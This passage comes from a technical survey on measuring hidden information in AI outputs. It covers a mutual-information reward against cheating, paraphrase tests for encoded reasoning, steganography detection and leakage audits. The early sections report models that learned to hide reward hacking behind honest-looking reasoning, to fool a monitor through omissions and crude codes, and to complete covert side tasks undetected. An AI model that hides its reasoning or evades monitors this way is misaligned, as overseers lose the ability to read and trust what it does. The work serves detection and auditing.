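where π is the probability the model assigns to the answer. The estimate is high when the answer is likely after its own reasoning and unlikely after the other 15 texts. Like InfoNCE with a batch of 16, it cannot exceed log₂ 16, or 4 bits, however much the reasoning reveals about the answer.

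### Rewarding a model for informative reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues designed the estimator mainly as a training reward, for which a ceiling matters less. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on three tasks that allowed cheating. In the coding task, a program had to pass two visible tests, so the model could hard-code the expected answers. In the maths task, any negative number counted as correct. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, and any statement that compiled, even a meaningless one, earned the reward.

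On the maths and Lean tasks, models rewarded only for success learned to write reasoning that looked honest and then give an answer that cheated, even though nobody had penalised them for revealing the cheating. Rewarding models for passing a monitor's inspection made the problem worse on all three tasks. When the researchers added the mutual information reward, the coding model stopped cheating, the maths model never started, and the Lean model cheated less but did not stop.

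A separate model scored how completely the reasoning explained the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Training reward | Coding | Maths | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Success and passing the monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Success, passing the monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility scores were above 3.9 out of 4 in all nine cases, including those where the reasoning concealed cheating. Legibility is therefore little evidence that a model's reasoning is candid.

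These results support using the reward in training, but the estimate is less reliable for predicting whether a monitor will succeed. Under pressure from the monitor, the estimate and the monitor's accuracy fell together, with rank correlations of 0.93 on coding and 0.87 on maths. With the mutual information reward, the correlations dropped to 0.35 and 0.04. On Lean, the correlation under monitor pressure was only −0.1. An auditor therefore could not infer from a high estimate that the monitor was working.

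In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for solving simple equations while its reasoning convinced the monitor that it would fail. Without the mutual information reward, the model left steps out of its reasoning. The monitor rejected nearly all of this reasoning, but the model still solved almost 60% of the equations.

The researchers then added the mutual information reward and reported five runs. In one, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and reasoned openly. In three, it combined omissions with a weak kind of code, sometimes writing deliberate mistakes that it ignored when giving its answer. In the remaining run, the monitor could no longer read the reasoning. That run had by far the highest mutual information estimate of any run, but the model also failed to solve the equations.

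Written reasoning can therefore have high mutual information and still contain a hidden code, because the estimator uses the model's own probabilities and so counts information that only the model can decode. The researchers suggest using the monitor's probabilities instead, so that the reward depends on what the monitor can decode, but they did not test this.

A model could also raise the estimate by copying its answer into its reasoning. The researchers looked for this by training the larger GPT-OSS-120B on science questions. When told in the prompt that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the model wrote the answer at least twice in 55% of its reasoning texts, compared with 4% under the standard prompt. The average estimate, divided by the length of the answer, rose only from 0.051 to 0.064. Repeating an answer raises the estimate little if the answer is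 also predictable from the other 15 texts for the same prompt.

### Paraphrasing the reasoning and retraining

Rewording a text should destroy a code that depends on its exact words. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, used this idea to test an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He collected 10,000 examples of reasoning that led to correct answers on maths problems and had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them. He then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, the version before reinforcement learning, on the original texts and another on the paraphrases.

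The two copies were almost equally accurate on MATH, a standard collection of maths problems. If the reasoning had worked partly through a code in its wording, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse. The reasoning itself clearly mattered, because models trained to answer with no reasoning, or after counting to 3,000, did poorly.

Anthropic used the same kind of comparison in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, no other leading developer had published a test meant to rule out encoded reasoning. The contents pages of Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) list no such test. The September card does cover how well a model can control its own reasoning text. In it, Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at this and at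 completing covert side tasks undetected, and takes these results as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

A null result such as Roger's can mean that there is no code, or that the code survived the paraphrasing. A paraphraser might leave the code intact or change it in a consistent way that a model can relearn, for example by turning every numbered list into a bulleted one. Roger tried to prevent this by introducing randomness and asking for a standard style. After reading the paraphrases, he judged that they had broken at least a fifth of any link between wording and reasoning. On that assumption, the model's true reliance on a code would be at most five times the observed difference, or about 7 percentage points, compared with more than 50 points for the reasoning as a whole. Roger did not measure that fraction, however, and he calls the argument a rough sketch.

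Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues measured how much hidden information paraphrasing removes when the code is known. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to encode an applicant's nationality in loan summaries using six different codes, and to decode it when deciding on the loan. They then had a model paraphrase the summaries, using either a prompt adapted from Roger's or a more aggressive one that told it to disrupt every possible code.

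| Code | Accuracy before | After Roger's prompt | After aggressive prompt | Advantage over sentinel before paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper- or lower-case headings | 100% | 100% | 61% | 52 points |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 100% | 96% | 74% | 34 points |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100% | 84% | 38% | 28 points |
| Active or passive voice | 100% | 50% | 52% | 27 points |
| Neutral summary or sceptical memo | 100% | 100% | 95% | 48 points |
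| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28 points |

Without nationality, the best possible accuracy is about 70%. The milder prompt eliminated only one of the six codes, so Roger's assumption of at least a fifth would have been wrong for most of them. Neither prompt removed the codes that depend on which facts the summary mentions or how it interprets them, because those codes survive any paraphrase that preserves the meaning.

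A positive result is also ambiguous. The copy trained on paraphrases might do worse because paraphrasing removed a code, because it damaged the reasoning, or because the new style was harder to learn. The aggressive prompt changed or lost relevant content in 16% of a sample of summaries, in one case turning annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones. Paraphrasing summaries that contained no code lowered a reader's accuracy from 67% to 59% on applications that deserved rejection.

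The researchers planted all six codes and did not carry out the retraining step, so this experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail but does not show that it failed for Claude. Maths also offers fewer opportunities than loan summaries for codes based on meaning.

Paraphrasing each passage while a model is still reasoning would avoid retraining. But Roger found that asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy by 7%, even without paraphrasing.

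The comparison with a sentinel found all six codes, but it also made errors. On summaries with coded headings, the sentinel was right only 48% of the time, partly because those summaries were longer and more hesitant than the ones it had learned from. When the researchers had it first rewrite each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%. The difference in style therefore accounted for about 17 of the 52 percentage points by which the sentinel had fallen short of perfect accuracy.

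### Looking for a rise in complexity

If a sender adds a message to a text without changing its meaning, the text might have to become more complicated. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, tries to make this idea precise. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A thousand repetitions of "ab" have low complexity, while a thousand random letters have high complexity. For an original text C, a hidden message P and an altered text M, the claimed theorem is

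K(M) ≥ K(C) + K(P) − O(log n)

where n is the combined length of the two texts.

The theorem fails as stated. It defines two texts as equivalent in meaning if some description S allows a program of fixed length to print either one. But S could be the two texts joined together, so any two texts would qualify. A sender could discard a long original and transmit only a short message, which would lower the complexity. The proof assumes that S can be recovered from the altered text, but the definition doesn't guarantee this. The bound holds if the altered text always allows exact reconstruction of the original, but few paraphrases would allow that.

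Even a repaired theorem would be of little use for reasoning that a model writes from scratch, because there is no original to compare it with. No measure of complexity can detect a perfectly secure sender either, because that sender's texts have the same distribution as ordinary ones.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Shportko instead uses the Binoculars score, a measure originally used to detect AI-written text. This score is based on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The score divides the logarithm of a text's perplexity under one model by a similar quantity that compares the predictions of two models.

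Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote passages of one to six sentences so that each sentence suggested one of eight colours, which let each sentence encode 3 bits. To suggest red, for instance, it added the word "bloodshed" to a sentence about finishing a project. A decoder identified 95.7% of the colours, and 54.8% after the passages were paraphrased. Guessing would identify 12.5%.

Across 300 passages, the average score was 1.649 for the coded versions and 1.338 for their paraphrases. A paired t-test, which compares each passage with its own paraphrase, gave t = 5.11, with a p-value below one in a million. The averages differ, but that doesn't mean an auditor can classify a single text. The standard deviations were 1.230 for coded passages and 0.728 for paraphrases, much larger than the 0.31 difference between the averages. Because t grows with the square root of the number of pairs, 3,000 pairs with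 the same overlap would give a t of about 16, but individual texts would be no easier to tell apart.

The reported averages and spreads give a rough estimate of how well a detector would work on single texts. If the auditor sets the threshold so that 5% of paraphrased passages trigger a false alarm, the detector would catch about 24% of coded passages, assuming normally distributed scores. The highest coded score was 14.6, however, so the real distribution has a long upper tail. Under a log-normal distribution with the same averages and spreads, the detector would catch about 14%. If one text in a hundred contains a code, at least 95% of flagged texts will contain none.

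An auditor could instead paraphrase each suspect text and check whether its score falls. The score fell for 63.3% of the coded passages, compared with 50% expected by chance. But the experiment compared coded passages only with their paraphrases, not with the original sentences. Paraphrasing might lower the scores of uncoded passages just as often, because language models tend to replace unusual wording with common wording.

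Clumsier codes are easier to catch. In an earlier test that Shportko cites, acrostics (texts whose initial letters spell out a message) shifted scores by an average of 2.23 standard deviations. If the scores for texts with and without acrostics were both normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate would catch about 72% of the acrostics.

To detect a subtle code, the auditor could average the scores of several hundred reasoning texts from the same model. A shift of 0.31 would then be detectable, but only by comparison with the model's average score for clean reasoning, and the auditor has no clean reasoning to score.

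## Measuring leakage of protected data

The bank has to keep customers' data from outsiders whether or not the assistant hides anything on purpose. Leakage, I(D;Y) > 0, means only that an outsider's observations Y carry some information about the protected data D. A leak with larger mutual information can be much less dangerous than one with smaller mutual information.

*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) gives an example with a random secret of 8k bits, such as a 128-bit password when k is 16. One program prints the whole password if the password's last three bits are zero, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise prints the number 1. Another always prints only the last 17 bits.

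For the program that sometimes prints the whole password, the mutual information between password and output is k + 0.17 bits, or 16.17 bits when k is 16. The program prints all 128 bits in an eighth of its runs, which contributes 16 bits. The remaining 0.17 comes from the runs that print 1, which reveal only that the last three bits are not all zero. For the program that always prints 17 bits, the mutual information is k + 1, or 17 bits, so by this measure it is slightly worse. Yet an attacker who sees its output has one chance in 2¹¹¹ of guessing the password, compared with one chance in eight for the other program.

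Fano's inequality can't correct the ranking, because it gives only a loose upper bound on the attacker's success rate. For 17 bits of information about a 128-bit password, the bound is 14%, while the true rate is about one in 10³³. The average number of guesses an attacker needs is also misleading. For the program that sometimes prints the whole password, the average is about 10³⁸, because the runs that reveal almost nothing dominate the average.

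### The attacker's chance of guessing right

Smith proposes measuring the danger directly. The vulnerability of D is the probability that an attacker guesses it correctly in one try. Before seeing any output, the best guess is the likeliest value:

V(D) = max over d of p(d)

Afterwards, the attacker picks the likeliest value given each output, which succeeds with probability

V(D|Y) = Σ_y max over d of p(d) p(y|d)

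The Bayes risk is 1 − V(D|Y), the error rate of the best possible guesser. Min-entropy leakage compares the two chances of success on a logarithmic scale:

log₂( V(D|Y) / V(D) )

Each bit of min-entropy leakage doubles the attacker's chance of guessing right. If the secret is uniform and the program uses no randomness, the leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. The program that sometimes prints the whole password has 2¹²⁵ + 1 possible outputs, so it leaks about 125 bits, while the other program leaks 17 bits.

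Min-entropy leakage can also be zero when a model's replies depend on the protected data. Suppose 10% of customers are in debt, and one kind of reply goes to 80% of them but to only 40% of everyone else. A customer who gets that reply has an 18% chance of being in debt, so an attacker's best guess is still "not in debt". The attacker's success rate stays at 90% and the min-entropy leakage is zero, although the mutual information is about 0.04 bits. An auditor can avoid this problem by planting a secret drawn uniformly at random, because any dependence then improves the best guess for some output.

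Leakage from single questions can also be a poor guide to leakage over a whole conversation. Suppose an attacker asks the assistant yes-or-no questions about the password. "Is it X?" and "Is it greater than X?" both have two possible answers, so each leaks 1 bit by Smith's measure. After 128 questions of the form "Is it X?", the attacker's chance of guessing the password is only 129 in 2¹²⁸, whereas 128 well-chosen "greater than" questions reveal it. Mutual information is a better guide here because it is almost zero for "Is it X?" and 1 bit for a comparison with the middle value.

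### Attackers with other goals

A program that always prints all but the last three bits of the password also has a min-entropy leakage of 125 bits. Smith observes that this program may or may not be as dangerous as the one that sometimes prints the whole password, depending on whether the attacker can guess repeatedly and what happens after a wrong guess.

Mário Alvim and colleagues introduced g-leakage in 2012 to represent such differences. The auditor lists the guesses or actions w open to the attacker and assigns each a gain g(w,d) for every possible secret d. As Romanelli and Palamidessi (2020), in *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning*, define it, the attacker's best expected gain after seeing the output is

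V_g(D|Y) = Σ_y max over w of Σ_d p(d) p(y|d) g(w,d)

The g-leakage is the ratio of an attacker's best expected gain (V_g) with the output to the best expected gain without it, or the difference between the two. If an exactly correct guess earns 1 and any other guess earns 0, V_g is the ordinary vulnerability. Other gain functions can represent an attacker who wants only part of the secret, or one for whom a guess of a person's location is more valuable the closer it is to the true location.

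| Attacker | Expected gain if the program prints everything one time in eight | Expected gain if it always prints all but three bits |
|---|---|---|
| One guess | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Eight guesses | 0.125 | 1 |
| One optional guess, with a loss of 1 if it is wrong | 0.125 | 0 |

In the last row, an attacker who occasionally sees a full printout guesses only after seeing one, so the guess is never wrong. An attacker missing three bits would guess wrong seven times out of eight, so it is better not to guess. The right gain function for the bank depends on whether it locks an account after a failed login.

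### Estimating leakage without opening the system

All of these formulas require the probability of every output under every secret, and nobody can list those probabilities for free text. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) shows that an auditor can instead estimate leakage with ordinary machine learning. The auditor runs the system on many secrets, trains a classifier to predict the secret from the output, and measures the classifier's error rate on new runs.

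No classifier can have a true error rate below the Bayes risk. Some learning rules are universally consistent, meaning their error approaches the Bayes risk as the training data grow, whatever the distribution. The auditor can therefore use the error of any such rule to estimate the Bayes risk, and calculate the min-entropy leakage from that estimate. One example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which finds the most similar output in the training data and predicts the secret that produced it. If there are infinitely many possible outputs, the rule has to take a vote among several neighbours, whose number must grow with the sample but more slowly.

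With limited data, the classifier may be far from the best possible, so this method tends to underestimate leakage. After allowing for sampling error, the classifier's success rate on new runs still gives a lower bound on leakage, just as a decoder's success rate does for a planted secret.

No method can guarantee how far the estimate falls short, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Under this theorem, any two learning rules make the same number of errors on outputs that never appeared in the training data, averaged over all possible systems with equal weight, even if one rule guesses at random. For any rule an auditor chooses, another rule would learn faster on some system. In an audit of free text, almost every reply is new, so the theorem applies to nearly all of the test data.

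A rule that suits the regularities of real systems can do very well, because real systems are not random draws from all possible systems. Cherubin and colleagues therefore recommend running several rules and keeping the one that converges fastest. Their tool, F-BLEAU, combines nearest-neighbour rules with the older approach of counting how often each secret occurs with each output.

### How counting and learning compare

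Cherubin and colleagues tested these methods on systems whose Bayes risk they could calculate. The table shows how many samples each method needed to come within 5% of the true value, or within 0.05 when the true value was close to zero.

| System | Possible outputs | Counting | One neighbour | Several neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 secrets, little noise | 10,000 | 35,016 | 333 | 458 |
| 100 secrets, more noise | 10,000 | 152,904 | 152,698 | 68,058 |
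| 2 secrets, alternating outputs | 10,000 | 22,908 | 29,863 | 62,325 |
| 400 locations, lightly blurred | 115,600 | Over 75,000 | Over 75,000 | 19,948 |

Counting provides no information about outputs missing from the sample, so it needs several times as many samples as there are possible outputs. With little noise, each secret's outputs cluster together, and a nearest-neighbour rule needs only a few examples of each secret. With more noise, the clusters overlap, and using a single neighbour is no better than counting. A vote among several neighbours is then more reliable.

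Cherubin and colleagues designed the system with alternating outputs to mislead the neighbour rules. Each output completely determines the secret, but adjacent outputs always belong to opposite secrets. A nearest-neighbour rule therefore gets most unseen outputs wrong, while the counting method has to guess and gets half of them right. At some sample sizes, the vote among several neighbours did worse than random guessing, so an auditor who relied on it would have found no sign of a total leak.

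Text could pose the same problem if the auditor compares replies by their meaning and the choice of greeting carries the secret.

The location data came from check-ins in San Francisco. In a version with heavier noise, the true min-entropy leakage was 1.99 bits. leakiEst, an older counting-based tool, gave 2.59 bits because of plug-in bias, and F-BLEAU gave 1.86. In terms of the attacker's success rate, leakiEst's estimate was about 50% too high and F-BLEAU's about 8% too low. When another blurring method produced only 19 different outputs, both tools came within about 0.02 bits of the true value.

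Cherubin and colleagues also examined a flaw in electronic passports. Some passports took a different amount of time to reject a replayed message if it had originally been meant for them, which allowed an attacker to track their owners. Other researchers had proposed padding the response times, and Cherubin and colleagues tested whether any leakage remained, using about 1,000 timings. An attacker who guessed whether the passport was the same one without using the timings would be right half the time. LeakiEst found evidence of leakage in two of four cases. In the other two, F-BLEAU's classifiers were right 51% and 54% of the time, which Cherubin and colleagues take as proof that an attack exists.

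That conclusion is too strong. With 1,000 independent tests, chance alone would typically move the success rate by about 1.6 percentage points either way, so a rate of 51% is no evidence of a leak and 54% is modest evidence at best. F-BLEAU does not provide confidence intervals, and according to the paper that introduced it, no method can for continuous outputs without stronger assumptions. *Statistical Estimation of Min-Entropy Leakage* (Chothia and Kawamoto, 2014) derives a confidence interval for estimates from counting.

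### Learning the attacker's best action

Romanelli and Palamidessi extend the approach to g-leakage by changing the training data. For each recorded pair of secret and output, the auditor calculates the gain from every possible guess. The auditor then adds copies of each guess to the training set, paired with that output, in proportion to its gain: five copies for a gain of 5, one for a gain of 1. A classifier that learns to predict the most common guess for each output therefore learns the guess with the highest expected gain.

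Large or fractional gains can make this training set enormous. An auditor who controls the system's inputs can avoid this. The auditor first draws a guess, with a probability that reflects its expected gain, then draws a secret for which that guess earns a gain, and runs the system on that secret.

Their worst-case bounds show that measuring an attack's success rate takes far less data than ruling out a better attack. For example, if an attacker wants only the first digit of a PIN and the system has 10,000 possible outputs, about 1,130 test runs are enough to measure a given classifier's success rate to within 5 percentage points with 99% confidence. The bound requires about 19 million training runs to guarantee, with the same confidence, that the classifier is within 5 points of the best possible rule.

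In practice the estimates were usually much more accurate than the bounds imply. The tests covered noisy numbers, locations, heart patients' records, and a 128-bit password checker whose response time reveals how far the check got before failing. Neural networks and nearest-neighbour rules were far more accurate than counting when there were many possible outputs.

### Secrets in prompts and in training data

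The same framework applies to language models. In the PIN experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, if the PINs were uniform random draws, the attacker's chance of guessing a PIN rose from 1 in 10,000 to 48%. That is a min-entropy leakage of 12.2 bits out of a possible 13.3, or 11.8 bits at the lower end of the confidence interval. The same result gave a bound on mutual information of 5.4 bits, which does not show that leakage to an attacker with one guess is close to the maximum.

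Measuring leakage of training data requires a different design, because a finished model has seen one fixed collection of text and a constant has no entropy. An auditor who controls the training can add records for 1,000 invented customers, each with a random four-digit PIN, and later ask the model for every PIN. If it gives 30 correctly, the chance of a correct guess has risen from 0.01% to 3%, which is a min-entropy leakage of 8.2 bits. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of only 0.2 bits of mutual information because, as in Smith's example, complete recovery in a small share of cases looks negligible when averaged over all of them.

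This design measures leakage by recovering PINs, so the result needs no separate check against an attack, though a better attack might recover more. The 1,000 trials share a single model, so they are not fully independent, and a model from another training run might memorise different customers' PINs.

### Extra information in named concepts

"Leakage" has another meaning in research on concept bottleneck models, which are supposed to make predictions only through concepts that people can understand. For example, a model might score a photograph of a skin lesion for the presence of dots and streaks, then use those scores to predict whether the lesion is melanoma. A doctor can check and correct the scores. Some systems built on language models have the same structure. The language model gives a probability for each possible answer to a fixed set of questions, and a rule turns these probabilities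 into a decision.

A concept's score can carry information beyond whether the concept is present. If the model scores streaks at 0.91 in malignant lesions and 0.93 in harmless ones, both numbers mean "streaks present", but the difference reveals the diagnosis. This fits the earlier definition of a hidden message, with the diagnosis as the secret and the true concepts as the overt content, although no outsider learns anything confidential. Researchers can also create this kind of leakage deliberately to test the measures.

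Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use conditional mutual information. With L for the label, C for the true concepts and Ĉ for the model's scores, their measure is

I(L;Ĉ|C)

As in conditional probing, the estimate is the difference in average log loss between a classifier that sees only the true concepts and one that also sees the scores.

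To validate the measure, they generated data with 500 or 2,500 random features. Some features determined the true concepts, and the rest added a signal to the concept scores and influenced the label. Using more features for the concepts therefore left fewer to leak. Across 30 levels of induced leakage, the estimates fell as leakage decreased in nearly all settings. They fell most consistently when computed with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. With random forests, another tree-based method, the estimates often barely changed and were frequently negative.

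Makonnen and colleagues regard the negative values as a technical problem that leaves the overall trend meaningful. This view is reasonable for comparing models, but the experiment did not calculate the true number of bits at each level. It shows that the measure can usually rank leaks, but not whether any particular value is right. An error that can push an estimate below zero might also push one above zero, and a positive value would not look wrong.

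Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare each score with the corresponding true concept. Their concepts-task score measures how much more the model's score reveals about the label:

CTLᵢ = max( 0, [ I(Ĉᵢ;L) − I(Cᵢ;L) ] / H(L) )

The interconcept score measures how much more two of the model's scores reveal about each other than the true concepts do:

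ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ)/√(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ)) )

Both use the KSG estimator, and the researchers average them over all the concepts.

The researchers induced leakage by giving concept accuracy less weight in training. One pair of models, which classified images of three-dimensional shapes, predicted both the concepts and the label almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model was as accurate as a predictor trained on true concepts, but the other fell 67 percentage points short because it had relied on extra information in the concept scores. Both leakage measures distinguished the two models. They also stayed near zero for models that round every concept to yes or no and learn the concepts separately from the label, which should prevent leakage.

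Across eight datasets, the correlation with this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for the concepts-task score and from 0.41 to 0.86 for the interconcept score. Both correlations were lowest on real images of skin lesions, where the concepts-task score explains only about a quarter of the variation.

These scores examine one or two quantities at a time, so they can miss a leak spread over several, just as pairwise comparisons miss a one-time pad. Suppose the final digits of two concept scores look random, but their sum is even for malignant lesions and odd for harmless ones. If the two diagnoses are equally likely and the true concepts don't predict them, both of Parisini and colleagues' measures are zero, while I(L;Ĉ|C) is 1 bit. Subtraction can also hide a leak, because when a model detects a concept badly, its score loses legitimate information about the label, and that loss can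 cancel out the leaked information.

### When a clean score means the concepts do little

A concept's representation may also contain information the model cannot use. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from pictures of fictional robots, in which a known rule links a robot's body parts to its type. They left some foot shapes out of the training data and the list of concepts. One kind of model, CEM, represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. A probe trained on robots with the missing foot shapes recovered those shapes from these numbers with 99% accuracy. But probes trained on the familiar shapes were right only 30% to 90% of the time on the missing ones, and the model made little use of the information.

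Skirzyński and colleagues tested whether models relied on extra information by replacing each model's concept scores with its own yes-or-no answers. For example, a streak score of 0.91 would become 1. This doesn't change which concepts are marked as present. But when an automated method had chosen or labelled the concepts, accuracy fell about as much as it did when the researchers substituted the true values. For one model with automatically labelled concepts, substituting the true values lowered accuracy from 72% to 54%.

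Part of such a drop may not come from leakage, because rounding also discards the model's confidence that a concept is present, which a predictor can legitimately use. I(L;Ĉ|C) handles this better because it measures only the information the scores add about L once the true concepts are known.

But any measure computed from the scores can be near zero because the model bypasses them. ECBM, another design in the benchmark, detects concepts from an internal representation of the image and, until someone corrects a concept, predicts the label from that same representation. Its label prediction can draw on the image directly, so training is unlikely to put extra information into the scores. The scores could match the true concepts perfectly and still have almost no effect on the predicted label.

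The benchmark results are consistent with such a bypass. With automatically labelled concepts, ECBM's accuracy fell from 84% to 66% after the researchers corrected at most one concept per robot. An auditor can look for a bypass by training separate predictors on the concept scores alone. If the full model predicts the label much more accurately than the best predictor the auditor can train, the model is probably getting information by another route.

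## Sample sizes, controls and reporting in an audit

Suppose the assistant's prompt states whether a customer's account is under investigation for fraud, and tells the assistant to keep this from the customer. To test whether the replies reveal this yes-or-no flag anyway, an auditor writes a large set of customer questions, tosses a fair coin for each one to decide what the prompt will state, and records one reply per question. The flag is then a planted secret with an entropy of exactly 1 bit.

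The auditor starts with a few hundred pilot replies and looks for wording that seems to vary with the flag. Suppose the pilot suggests that the assistant opens with "Hello" more often when the account is flagged, and with "Hi" more often when it isn't. The auditor writes this feature down, sets the pilot aside and collects new replies.

### From mutual information to a sample size

The likelihood-ratio test compares how well two models fit the data, one that allows the greeting to depend on the flag and one that doesn't. Its statistic, G², is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods. As Marinescu (2026), in *Mutual Information second order expansion is the Pearson's chi-square statistic*, shows, this is the plug-in estimate of mutual information under another name:

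G² = 2n Î

Here n is the number of replies and Î is the estimate in nats. Suppose the auditor collects 570 replies:

| | "Hello" | "Hi" |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 159 | 126 |
| Not flagged | 126 | 159 |

The plug-in estimate is 0.0067 nats (0.0097 bits), which gives a G² of 7.66. Pearson's chi-square, the best-known statistic for testing independence, is 7.64. The two are close because Pearson's statistic is the leading term in the expansion of G² around independence.

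If the greeting doesn't depend on the flag, G² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (a − 1)(b − 1) degrees of freedom, where a and b are the numbers of possible values. With one degree of freedom, G² exceeds 3.84 by chance in 5% of audits and 7.66 in about 0.6%. The auditor can therefore reject independence.

To plan the sample size, the auditor needs to know how G² behaves when there is a leak. Gudicha, Schmittmann and Vermunt (2016), in *Statistical power of likelihood ratio and Wald tests in latent class models*, set out the standard calculation. With a real effect, the statistic follows a noncentral chi-square distribution, whose shift λ is n times twice the expected gain in log-likelihood per observation. In a test of independence, that gain is the mutual information, so

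λ = 2nI

With one degree of freedom, G² behaves like the square of a normal variable with a mean of √λ and a standard deviation of 1. That variable has to exceed 1.96, the square root of 3.84. To do so 80% of the time, its mean must be 0.84 higher, at 2.80, so λ must be 7.85. For a leak of 0.01 bits, or 0.00693 nats,

n = 7.85 / (2 × 0.00693) ≈ 570

With a leak of this size, "Hello" opens 55.9% of replies about flagged accounts and 44.1% of replies about other accounts. The required number of replies is inversely proportional to the mutual information, so detecting a leak of 0.0001 bits, where the percentages are 50.6% and 49.4%, takes about 57,000 replies.

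Features with more categories need more data. The table assumes 5% significance and 80% power.

| Categories in the feature | Required λ | Replies to find 0.01 bits | Replies to find 0.0001 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.85 | 570 | 57,000 |
| 10 | 15.7 | 1,130 | 113,000 |
| 1,000 | 117 | 8,400 | 840,000 |

With 1,000 categories and no leak, G² has a mean of 999 and a standard deviation of 45. To be detected, a leak has to raise G² by more than this chance variation would explain.

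The chi-square approximation is also unreliable in the last row. *Mutual information of Contingency Tables and Related Inequalities* (2014) found that the mutual information statistic can follow the chi-square distribution much more closely than Pearson's, but that depends on having enough data in each cell. If 8,400 replies fall into 1,000 equally common categories, each category holds about eight. Without any leak, the average G² is then about 1,096, above the 5% threshold of 1,074. An auditor who relied on the chi-square table would raise a false alarm in about two out of three audits.

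*Learned Practical Guidelines for Evaluating Conditional Entropy and Mutual Information* reports a similar failure. With 2,000 samples of two independent normal variables, each divided into 12 to 102 clusters, all 16 resulting tables led to a false rejection of independence. Finding the threshold by shuffling, as described below, fixes this, but the test with 1,000 categories then needs slightly more data, roughly 9,000 replies.

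These figures also assume that the auditor reads the feature without error. If a model classifies the tone of each reply and is wrong 20% of the time, a leak of 0.01 bits shrinks to a measured 0.0036 bits, and the required sample grows from 570 to about 1,600. Gudicha and colleagues found the same pattern when researchers infer a person's hidden class from imperfect indicators. For features too complicated for a formula, they suggest simulating about a million observations with the assumed effect, computing the statistic and dividing it by the number of observations to get λ per observation.

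### Why measuring costs more

The 570 replies are enough to show that a leak exists, but too few to estimate its size well. Guessing "flagged" after every "Hello" is right for 318 of them, or 55.8%. With 95% confidence, the true success rate is at least 52.4%, so by Fano's inequality the leak is at least 0.0016 bits. Estimating a leak of 0.01 bits to within 10% takes about 110,000 replies, nearly 200 times as many as detecting it.

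Even that measures only the information in the greeting. To measure the information in the whole text, the auditor needs a general-purpose estimator, with consistency checks like those of Abdelaleem and colleagues.

### Shuffling the secrets

A permutation test replaces the chi-square table with a comparison made from the auditor's own data:

1. Compute the statistic for the real pairs of flags and replies. Here it is 7.66.
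2. Leave the replies in place and deal the 570 flags out among them at random. There are still 285 flagged replies and 285 that open with "Hello", but any link between the two is gone.
3. Compute the statistic again in exactly the same way. If the original computation included training a decoder, train it again on the shuffled data.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, say m = 999.
5. Count the shuffles, b, whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

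If five shuffles reach 7.66, the p-value is 6/1,000.

The formula adds 1 to count the real data as one more random arrangement. Many programs instead report b/m, which *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows is usually too small. With 20 shuffles and a 5% threshold, b/m gives a false-alarm rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves when the corrected formula is exact. If the same shuffle can come up twice, the formula gives p-values that are slightly too large, which makes false alarms less likely.

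Shuffling controls for estimator bias because it keeps the number of replies, categories and flags the same. If there is no leak, a bias such as the 0.17 bits from 1,000 sparse categories affects the real and shuffled estimates alike.

Comparing the real estimate with shuffled ones works only for deciding whether there is any dependence. When there is a leak, subtracting the average shuffled estimate from the real one doesn't give its size. If every reply is unique and counts as its own category, the plug-in estimate is 1 bit for the real data and for every shuffle, so the difference is zero even if every reply states the flag outright.

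Shuffling also doesn't remove confounding. It breaks every link between flags and replies, including those unrelated to concealment, so a low p-value indicates that flags and replies are dependent but doesn't identify the cause.

### How an audit goes wrong

**The secret correlates with the topic.** Suppose the auditor takes the flag from real customer records instead of setting it by coin toss. If 60% of customers under investigation ask about blocked payments, compared with 20% of other customers, and the two groups are the same size, the topic alone gives 0.12 bits of information about the flag. That is twelve times the leak the audit was designed to find, and it would appear even if the assistant had never seen the flag. The auditor can detect this problem by testing whether the customers' questions predict the flag without the replies, and can avoid it by assigning the flag at random.

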